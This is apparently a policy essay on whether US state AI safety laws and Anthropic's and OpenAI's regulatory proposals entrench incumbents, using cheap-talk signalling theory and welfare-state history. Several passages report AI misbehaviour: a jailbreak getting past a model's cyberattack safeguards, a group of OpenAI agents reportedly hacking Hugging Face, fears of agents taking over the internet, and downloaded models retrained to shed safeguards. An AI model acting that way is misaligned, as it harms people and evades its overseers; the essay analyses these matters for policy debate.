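Airia (2026), which sells AI management software, predicts that the Illinois duties "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement". Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, tells buyers to include the documents required by SB 53 in their checks on suppliers. Both companies profit when customers worry about compliance, so their statements are weak evidence of what buyers do. Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that revenue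 exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens, but he doesn't say how large those burdens are. A survey of buyers' contracts would be more informative than any of these statements.

If customers asked for evidence of safety, most start-ups could pass on documents from the developer whose model they build on. It would be harder for a company like Cohere, which trains its own models and sells them to businesses. Cohere competes directly with the companies that have to publish safety frameworks, and it may have to write one to win the same customers even if the law doesn't require one. That would be a real disadvantage, but it would come from customers' demands, and some of them would have asked for evidence of safety without any law.

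Differences between state laws could also multiply fixed costs, though lawyers disagree about how much. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe "an emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard".

The AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are fairly similar. Latham & Watkins expects that developers who already comply in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. Some differences will still create needless work. For example, registration lasts two years in New York but one in Illinois, and Illinois requires large developers to submit risk summaries in a machine-readable format. A company below both thresholds is exempt in all three states, so these laws don't add to its compliance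 costs.

That could change if another state chose a different test. *SB 53 FAQs* describes a Michigan bill that would have covered any developer that had spent over $100 million on training a single model in the past year, whatever its revenue. If a state passed such a law, a new developer could be exempt in three states but need a safety plan and an annual audit in the fourth.

### Metcalf's warning and Amodei's reply

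In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, which he describes as powerful organisations using regulations to "unjustly enrich themselves". He writes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation, but only a few authors have warned about capture. He also discusses the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause, and criticises a few proposals for reducing the risk.

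His warning is reasonable, because broad support for a cause makes it easier for companies to hide behind, as Yandle's bootleggers hid behind the Baptists. But he is describing what captured rules would do, and the laws in these three states don't fit that description well. Their direct costs fall on the richest developers, and it is hard to see how those companies would profit from paying for audits that their smaller competitors are exempt from. The richest developers may gain if customers start to distrust exempt companies, but there is little evidence of that so far.

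The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried more about weak rules, which would need different remedies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of the companies, requiring more transparency about industry's influence, and giving civil society more access to policymakers. These measures would help against either kind of capture, because a regulator with its own experts can recognise both loopholes and needless barriers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the strictest bills failed. That looks more like the outcome Wei's experts feared than the one Metcalf fears, though legislators may have preferred modest bills.

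In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected to what he called a Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with capture and capture with concentrated power. He found this "an overly simplified picture of the world", but also declined to endorse the opposite view, that regulation generally restrains companies and helps ordinary people. He thinks the effect depends on what a rule contains. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He added that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models require so much computing.

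Amodei also claimed that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. An incumbent that wanted to shut out rivals would be expected to ask for a low threshold, so the objection supports his claim if his account is accurate.

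He overstated the exemption when he said SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold. A company with little revenue still has some duties once it passes 10²⁶ operations, but those duties are light, so the mistake matters little in practice. He is right that the effect of a rule depends on its contents, but this means each proposal needs checking, because a company with good intentions towards its competitors could still support a rule that harms them. That includes proposals for government approval before release, where the costs could be far larger.

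### Which features protect entrants?

The revenue threshold is the main protection for smaller developers. As computing prices fall, a threshold based only on computing power covers smaller companies, while a revenue threshold exempts companies until they can afford to comply. Inflation will slowly lower the real value of the $500 million threshold, but legislators could prevent this by adjusting the figure each year.

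Exempting developers with low revenue can weaken safety, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework. New York's original spending test would have covered it. A legislature could cover any developer with either high revenue or very high spending on training, which would still exempt companies that are actually small.

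Increasing duties in stages also helps. The laws already do this by requiring only basic facts and incident reports from frontier developers with little revenue. They could add a middle stage that requires a short framework but no audit, which would make the jump in duties at $500 million in revenue smaller. Fines could also rise with revenue, instead of being capped at the same amount for a new entrant and for Google.

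Scheduled reviews can correct a threshold that has become too low or too high. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them. Only the legislature can act on the advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for being hard to update, and wants federal agencies to be able to set standards based on industry best practices. This would make the rules more flexible but could also make the incumbents' own methods compulsory for everyone, which is the danger Dickinson described. Frazier prefers sunset clauses, which end a law unless legislators renew it. They would force a proper review, but would also let opponents end a useful law by blocking a single vote.

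Free public testing would help entrants in a way that exemptions can't. If a government laboratory tested models at no charge, a small developer would avoid a large fixed cost and could show the results to a hospital or bank that wanted proof of safety. None of the three state laws provides for this. The nearest provision is the section of California's SB 53 that creates CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, but it takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

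## Is the critique stronger against release approval, open-weight limits and antitrust waivers?

California, New York and Illinois let developers decide whether to release a model, so their laws give nobody the power to turn a newcomer away. Three other policies could shut newcomers out. A government could block the release of models it considers dangerous, restrict models that anyone can download, or let the leading developers agree to slow down together. Anthropic has called for the first and third, and its critics accuse it of also wanting the second.

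### Blocking dangerous releases

Amodei wants the United States to regulate frontier AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside tests and a government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply these rules to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

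That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but the financial test would exempt most small firms. A start-up with $400 million in AI sales and a $900 million research budget, for example, would have no duties. The full duties would apply to a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and sold nothing, though the state laws require little of such a firm.

Developers above the thresholds would publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. They would also give an independent evaluator regular access to their most capable models and unredacted reports, and the evaluator would publish a review. A government agency could step in if a developer hadn't done this work, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, stop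 it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic's proposal is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, but Anthropic's recommended provisions don't require a developer to get permission before each release. The framework also sets out a range of options for the blocking power, including lighter ones that governments could start with. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have given officials more control than Anthropic's framework.

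David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He has also accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

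Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite safety rules that big chains probably find easier to follow. He added that China already has stricter laws than the United States on some subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it doesn't fit frontier AI very well. If an inspector takes months to approve one restaurant, diners have thousands of others, whereas a delay to one of the handful of companies that train frontier models matters much more.

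Sacks has a stronger case about approval queues, because an incumbent can keep selling its older models while it waits. A newcomer that spent $1 billion a year on research and had nothing to sell yet would spend about $83 million of its investors' money each month. Anthropic's sales were running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

The framework wouldn't make developers wait for permits, but they could have to wait for evaluators. They would have to start using one within six months of the law's enactment, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. As with auditors in Illinois, the few good evaluators might be busy with the largest developers, and a newcomer could then break the law through no fault of its own.

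Anthropic's proposed safeguards would require the agency to hold models of equal ability to the same standard and let developers challenge its decisions in court through a fast procedure. Officials could also assign highly rated evaluators at random, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one, and a common fund could pay them. These measures would protect a newcomer from favouritism but not from delay. A deadline would help with that. If no evaluator were free within 30 days, for example, the developer could rely on its own tests until one was.

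Free public testing would do more, because it would serve the same safety aim without making newcomers compete for evaluators. Anthropic says a government agency would ideally do this testing, possibly in place of private evaluators, so the main obstacle is building the agency.

Some other details of the plan should not appeal to an incumbent trying to exclude rivals. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Developers that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law, and Congress would override state laws only if it passed something at least as strong as the framework. OpenAI had published a plan of its own eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's plan for specifying pre-emption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions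 that would assess the models. With such a plan, Congress could enact pre-emption quickly and leave the rest for later.

However, a company risks little by endorsing a law that won't pass soon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. But within days, the government used this kind of power on Anthropic.

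### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

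Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with a US export-control order. The order did not require it to withdraw the models from the general public, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, so accounts that the government shut them down are slightly wrong. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

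Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and was unimpressed. It said the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

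Anthropic nevertheless repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet those conditions. The order differed from Anthropic's own plan in several ways.

| | Anthropic's plan | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new law | Existing export controls |
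| Who judges the risk | The developer and an independent evaluator | The government |
| Reasons | Evaluators and developers publish their findings | The letter gave no details, according to Anthropic |
| How a developer can object | A fast appeal to a court | Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department |
| Treatment of rivals | The same standard for models of equal ability | Anthropic's models only |

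The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he cited "significant progress" in talks, which Semafor describes as intense and daily. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

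Anthropic obeyed the order at once and still wanted Congress to create a power to block models, but it did not accept that the government had used its existing power properly. Its framework, which came out before the order, already contained the conditions that Anthropic said the order had failed to meet. This counts against the charge a critic could make of a double standard, that the company supported blocking models only until one of its own was blocked.

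Those conditions would also limit the government a good deal. One safeguard Anthropic suggests would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If a qualified evaluator had passed a model and officials then learned of a danger the evaluator had missed, they might have to wait for a new evaluation or find another law to use. Anthropic may be right that this limit is worth accepting to prevent arbitrary decisions. But the agency would have less power than the FAA comparison implies, because the FAA can ground an airliner it has already certified.

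The episode supports a different worry from the one Sacks raised, that official discretion over releases could shut out start-ups. Semafor reports that on the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. Federal officials were therefore deciding who could use the latest models of two leading companies, without statutory criteria for choosing. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days, during which it had access to senior officials and other products to sell. A start-up with one model might not have got daily talks, and it would have had no sales while it waited.

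Some of Anthropic's usual opponents also objected. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market policy analysts, wrote that the intervention was "nothing to celebrate" even for people who disagreed with Anthropic's regulatory strategy. They expected companies to hold back new models if the government could act without explanation. They would presumably prefer that the government had no power to block models, whereas Anthropic wants a law that defines that power. If the government is going to block models anyway, a law with published criteria and a right of appeal is better for newcomers than negotiation.

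### Models that anyone can download

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its models in a spying campaign. A US senator responded by calling for urgent regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people were frightening everyone "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". LeCun had an interest too, as Meta was the best-known American company giving its models away. Sacks and the investor Brad Gerstner have also accused closed-model developers of wanting restrictions on their competitors.

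The economic part of the accusation makes sense. When customers can use an open-weight model for free, a company can't charge much more for access to its closed model than the extra value customers see in it. A developer that wanted to use safety rules against its rivals should therefore insist that the rules cover open-weight models.

Open models also pose a real security problem, because nobody could turn one off as Anthropic turned off Fable 5. People who download one can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer may never know.

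The companies' written positions are less hostile to open models than the accusation implies. The section of Anthropic's framework on developers' duties has no clause about open models. In the August 2026 exchange with Gavin Baker that Kahn describes, Amodei also said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" and address their specific risks, though he thought such models only partly prevented the concentration of power. Sacks described their disagreement differently, saying that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute" while Sacks's side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

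OpenAI went further in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House that countries wanting the easiest access to American chips should ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. A spokesperson said OpenAI was setting out conditions for data centres and did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's. The security concern was reasonable, but DeepSeek had become a serious free competitor only two months earlier, and a ban would have helped OpenAI whatever its reasons. OpenAI released two open-weight models of its own that August, so it evidently did not object to open models as such.

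Anthropic's framework could still keep open models off the market without mentioning them. Suppose two models are equally capable of explaining how to make a dangerous virus, and both refuse to do so. The closed model's developer watches for users who try to get round the refusal, but anyone who downloads the open model can remove it. Under the framework, evaluators should take safeguards into account, so they could honestly pass the closed model and fail the open one. That would be a sound judgment about safety, but it would also give every company that sells closed models a large commercial advantage and hurt the start-ups and universities that build on open ones.

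How much the restriction would improve safety depends on what people can already download. If a Chinese developer has published an equally capable model, blocking an American one does little to stop a terrorist but still removes a competitor. Anthropic used similar reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June, when it argued that the government had little reason to recall a model for abilities that were widely available elsewhere. If that argument holds for Fable 5, it should also hold for open models whose abilities are widely available. The case for a restriction is strongest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because the argument would not apply to it.

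A less conspicuous clause could matter more to smaller rivals. Anthropic wants covered developers to have channels for reporting "distillation attacks" to the government and to one another. In such an attack, a competitor trains a model on a better model's outputs without permission. Developers have good reason to stop this, because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But distillation is also one of the cheapest ways to catch up with a leading company. If the leaders share information about who is doing it, they could end up treating ordinary customers who build competing products as attackers. The law could reduce this risk by defining an attack narrowly and letting accused companies see the evidence.

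Society can also reduce the danger without restricting any model. The second part of the framework recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new outbreaks and strengthening the software that hospitals and power grids rely on. These measures exclude no one from the market, and Anthropic notes that they work "wherever the capability originates", which includes models that Chinese companies have already released. But they take years to put in place and may not be enough against the worst biological weapons, so they reduce the need to restrict open models but don't rule it out.

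### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, but not to stop training altogether.

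Under his plan, each frontier developer would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Altman agreed within a day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports both responses and explains the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted for the second step. The waiver would let competitors hold safety talks without breaking antitrust law, and governments would not have to take part.

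Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of such talks. If carmakers agreed to delay better engines, drivers would get worse cars and the carmakers would save on development costs. An agreement to delay better AI models would harm customers in a similar way, unless it prevented a disaster that would have harmed them more.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the plan a cartel, although he accepts that AI needs rules. Besides the credit-rating agencies, he cites an exemption from European competition law that carmakers won in 1985. They had argued that cars were so complex and important to safety that manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them. That exemption covered agreements between a carmaker and its own dealers. Amodei's waiver would cover agreements between direct competitors, which are usually more dangerous, so the comparison if anything understates the waiver's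 risks.

Gomez's complaint is less convincing about limits on the speed of development. Cohere is well behind the largest developers, so it should benefit if they slow down and it doesn't. A limit can hurt a smaller company only if it applies to that company too, and even then the effect depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test of ability and a challenger's scores 80. If nobody may improve by more than 10 points a year, and the leader improves by that much, the challenger can never catch up. If instead nobody may score above 110 until better safety methods exist, the challenger can draw level while the leader waits.

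Such a ceiling would serve the safety aim at least as well, because the danger comes from what a model can do, not from how fast its developer got there. Amodei, though, has mostly written about pace. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. These might mainly restrict the leading companies, because only they have models good enough to do most of the research. But a limit on every company's rate of progress would protect Anthropic's position, whatever Amodei intends.

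Standards could also exclude companies that had no part in setting them. If customers started asking every supplier for the results of the agreed tests, Cohere would have to pass tests that its competitors had designed around their own models. Letting any developer join the talks and publishing draft standards would reduce this risk. Having an official attend would too, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's suggestion that governments need only give permission.

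### Is a waiver necessary?

Sacks replied that companies were free to slow down without anyone's help. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. They have a point, as Anthropic invited evaluators in without a waiver, and OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. But two weeks sets a company back little compared with a year, during which competitors that hadn't slowed down could overtake it.

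The legal risk is also real. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers may well lose, because they would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. But if a few essays and posts can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will be nervous about a private meeting.

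Regulators could also address that by issuing guidance instead of a formal waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. With similar guidance for AI, regulators could let developers exchange test methods and incident reports while warning them not to discuss prices, customers or release dates.

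Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust waiver "a ruse", though they too propose a way to structure safety talks. If "ruse" means that Amodei doesn't believe in the danger, I think it's unlikely, because he has given up some secrecy to outside evaluators and would gain little from a waiver that covered only safety. But the waiver would remain in force even if his intentions changed, and the other companies in the talks may have different intentions.

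An American waiver would also not protect the same companies in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and its informal protection for competitors who set standards together covers only sustainability. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell in Europe, so an agreement to slow down could break EU law even if it were legal in the United States.

Guidance would not cover a mutual limit on progress, the part of the plan that most needs legal protection. Congress could impose that limit itself. The companies would then not need to agree on one, and smaller developers could argue about the terms in public hearings. On 21 September OpenAI called for international standards, which governments could also set without a private agreement. Legislation is slower than a waiver, and Amodei thinks time is short. That may justify a waiver that expires after a year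 or so, but not an open-ended one.

### Who checks the companies?

All of this depends on evaluators who can find out whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic says it will give them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

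Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the comparison fails. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he points out that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

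Karpf is right that a company can withdraw an invitation. His objection about pay is easier to meet. Anthropic's framework had already suggested that a common industry fund could pay evaluators, and that they might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. The right to publish would also help, because evaluators could reveal a serious problem without the company's consent. But until these protections are law, they depend on the goodwill of the company being inspected.

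On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House did not make these measures law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the accord for recommending steps like his across the industry, but by November he was asking Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

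Even honest evaluators could become a barrier to entry. A newcomer might struggle to find one, or hesitate to show its unreleased models to people who also work with its competitors. A law could require evaluators to accept smaller clients and keep separate teams for competing companies. Karpf would rather rely on regulators than on the industry's own arrangements. He cites a suggestion from Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could use its existing powers more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would require no approved list of evaluators and would burden the richest developers most. But it would apply mainly after something had gone wrong, which is too late for the kind of accident Amodei fears.

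## How can one tell a sincere position from a strategic one?

A company's position is sincere if the company believes the policy is good and would support it even without gaining from it. It is strategic if the company takes it to gain something or to avoid something worse. When Amodei says governments should be able to block dangerous models, the statement alone doesn't show which kind of position it is. Outsiders have to judge from other evidence, such as what the company gave up by taking the position, when it did so, and what its lobbyists were asking for at the time.

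### Why statements reveal so little

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from them. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender can't credibly report exactly what it knows, only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls in.

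Suppose a legislator wants the strictness of a law to match the danger from AI, with both on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the company knows the danger, and the legislator thinks every level equally likely. The company always wants a law 10 points laxer than the legislator does. If the legislator believed whatever number the company gave, it would report 60 when the danger was 70. The legislator would learn to add 10, the company would start subtracting 20, and soon the legislator could learn nothing from the reports.

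The company can still tell the truth in vaguer terms, by saying "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The legislator will set the law at the middle of the range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". If the danger is really 80, the company would like a law at 70. That is closer to 85 than to 35, so it honestly says "high". If the danger is 60, it would like a law at 50 and honestly says "low". With this much bias, no system of three or more ranges would keep the company truthful. If the company wanted a law 25 or more points laxer, the legislator would learn nothing from what it said.

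Crawford and Sobel also found that a listener can expect to do better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes, a sender who shares all the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one who gains only what the listener loses can reveal nothing useful. AI companies are somewhere in between, because they don't want a catastrophe either. So their statements should carry some information, though not much detail.

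To interpret those statements, however, a legislator must know which way the company is biased, and the two critiques differ on this. On the double-standard view, companies want laxer rules than the public does, so their warnings about danger are believable but their reassurances are not. On the ladder view, incumbents want stricter rules, so they would exaggerate the danger. One sceptic could therefore see Altman's 2023 call for licences as a credible admission, while another could see it as self-serving exaggeration.

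A company risks more by lying in some statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes lying without penalty and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A large developer's claims about catastrophic risk now fall between them, because California can fine it for misleading the public. "We support sensible regulation" is still close to the no-penalty end, because nobody could prove it false.

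Actions can be more informative than statements. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of an employer trying to recognise able workers before hiring them. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 for the able worker and 1 for the less able one. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gains 1 in wages for 0.75 of effort. The less able worker would need 1.5 of effort for the same gain, so only the able worker gets the education. Education therefore identifies able workers even if it teaches them nothing.

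A sacrifice is therefore good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be unwilling to make it. Anthropic has reportedly given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. That is about five and a half hours' revenue at its August 2026 rate of sales, and a company that only wanted a reputation for responsibility might easily spend as much on advertising. Anthropic's refusal to back the Illinois liability shield is better evidence, because a company that cared only about its own interests would have valued the shield highly.

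### When business groups endorsed the welfare state

Political scientists have debated a similar question for decades about American business groups, which often endorsed new welfare programmes shortly before they became law. Some scholars concluded that business had wanted the programmes all along.

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, argued that people often support the best option they think they can get, which they called an "induced" or "strategic" preference. An AI company might prefer no law at all, tolerate a disclosure law and fear a liability law. If legislators are choosing only between disclosure and liability, it will campaign for disclosure. When the disclosure law passes, the company will look like a powerful supporter of regulation, even though it failed to get its first choice of no law at all.

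Hacker and Pierson think this happened with the Social Security Act of 1935, which created old-age and unemployment insurance. Marion Folsom, an executive at Eastman Kodak who served on a council advising on the law, estimated that only about 5 per cent of employers favoured anything like it. Many of those few feared the alternative would be worse.

When a manufacturers' association surveyed employers in 1910, 95 per cent favoured automatic payments to workers injured on the job, because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. These employers really did want a law, but for a selfish reason. Whether a company wants a rule is therefore a separate question from why it wants it. Critics who accuse AI companies of a double standard deny that the companies want binding rules, while those who accuse them of pulling up the ladder accept that they do and object to their reasons. Proof that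 OpenAI truly wanted licences in 2023 would refute the first accusation and support the second.

Hacker and Pierson also warn against inferring a company's past attitude from its present one. After a law passes, companies may give up fighting it, get officials to soften it or sincerely come to like it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, but that is no evidence that the company wanted the law a year earlier, when it was lobbying against it.

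One way to tell is to look at who proposed the policy. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, divides participants in a policy debate into protagonists, who put a proposal on the agenda; consenters, who come to accept it later; and antagonists, who continue to oppose it. He thinks it reasonable to infer that protagonists really want the policy, but not that consenters do. By this standard, the frontier developers were at most consenters to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because legislators introduced those bills and the companies responded. But OpenAI seems to have been a protagonist of SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield, if the senator who introduced it was right to call it OpenAI's initiative. SB 3444 is therefore a better guide to what OpenAI wanted than the company's later endorsement of SB 315.

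### The Medicare letter

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, used business groups' archives to check whether they had really supported Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans. Before the November 1964 election, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it in any form. In January 1964, Karl Schlotterbeck of the Chamber told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". The Democrats then won a landslide, and the manufacturers' association's private records show that it expected some kind of programme to pass. By May 1965, Schlotterbeck agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for hospital care and was arguing about how best to help them.

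Private documents can mislead too. In February 1965 an official of the manufacturers' association wrote to John Byrnes, a Republican congressman who had proposed a smaller, voluntary alternative to President Johnson's plan. The official listed five features that he thought industry could strongly support. The political scientist Peter Swenson took the letter as a sign that business had come round. Broockman noticed that all five features were improvements on Johnson's plan, not on having no plan, so industry could support them without wanting any plan at all.

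Swenson replied in *Misrepresented Interests* that scholars too readily infer what businesses thought from the official positions of national business organisations, and that they discount evidence of support for moderate reforms. He has a point, although the manufacturers' association polled its members in January 1965 and found them almost unanimously against Medicare. Broockman accepts that these members may not have been typical of business as a whole. Letters from AI trade groups may likewise not reflect what AI companies in general think.

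Broockman gives four reasons why a group might misstate what it wants. It may back a compromise to avoid something worse, offer support in return for a place in the negotiations, or accept a policy it dislikes because of its later political effects. It may also hide its support in the hope of winning more concessions. This last reason could apply to Anthropic, which registered its position on SB 1047 as "support if amended". The Nation (2024) cites a Vox report that safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome the bill and were disappointed when it tried to weaken enforcement. Anthropic may have disliked the enforcement provisions, or it may have been bargaining over a bill it would have accepted anyway.

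### Rules that cost a rival more

Companies sometimes back a rule because it raises their rivals' costs. In 2004 Colorado's voters required utilities to get part of their electricity from renewable sources, over the opposition of Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants, could not. In 2007 Xcel joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program suggests that some companies opposed the weakening of American rules on fuel economy and methane for a similar reason. It adds that supporting such rules helps a company advertise itself as green.

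In the standard model of two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, a rule that raises both firms' unit costs benefits one firm only if it raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. If the firms also face a foreign competitor that the rule doesn't reach, the rival's cost has to rise by more than three times as much, because some of the customers the rival loses will buy from the foreign firm.

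In AI, for example, a company with very efficient screening might profit from a law that made developers screen every answer for dangerous content. The state laws passed so far mostly impose costs that don't depend on how much a developer sells, so they don't offer this kind of advantage.

### Five tests

Taken together, this research suggests five questions to ask about a company's position.

1. Does the position cost the company anything?
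2. Did the company take it before the rule looked likely to pass?
3. Does it match the company's private lobbying, the amendments it asks for and the conduct of its trade groups?
4. Does it survive a change in the company's interests?
5. Would a purely self-interested company have done the same?

The cost should include what the company's rivals would pay, since Xcel profited from supporting a stricter standard even though compliance wasn't free. It should leave out money the company would have spent anyway, for example on safety frameworks it already publishes.

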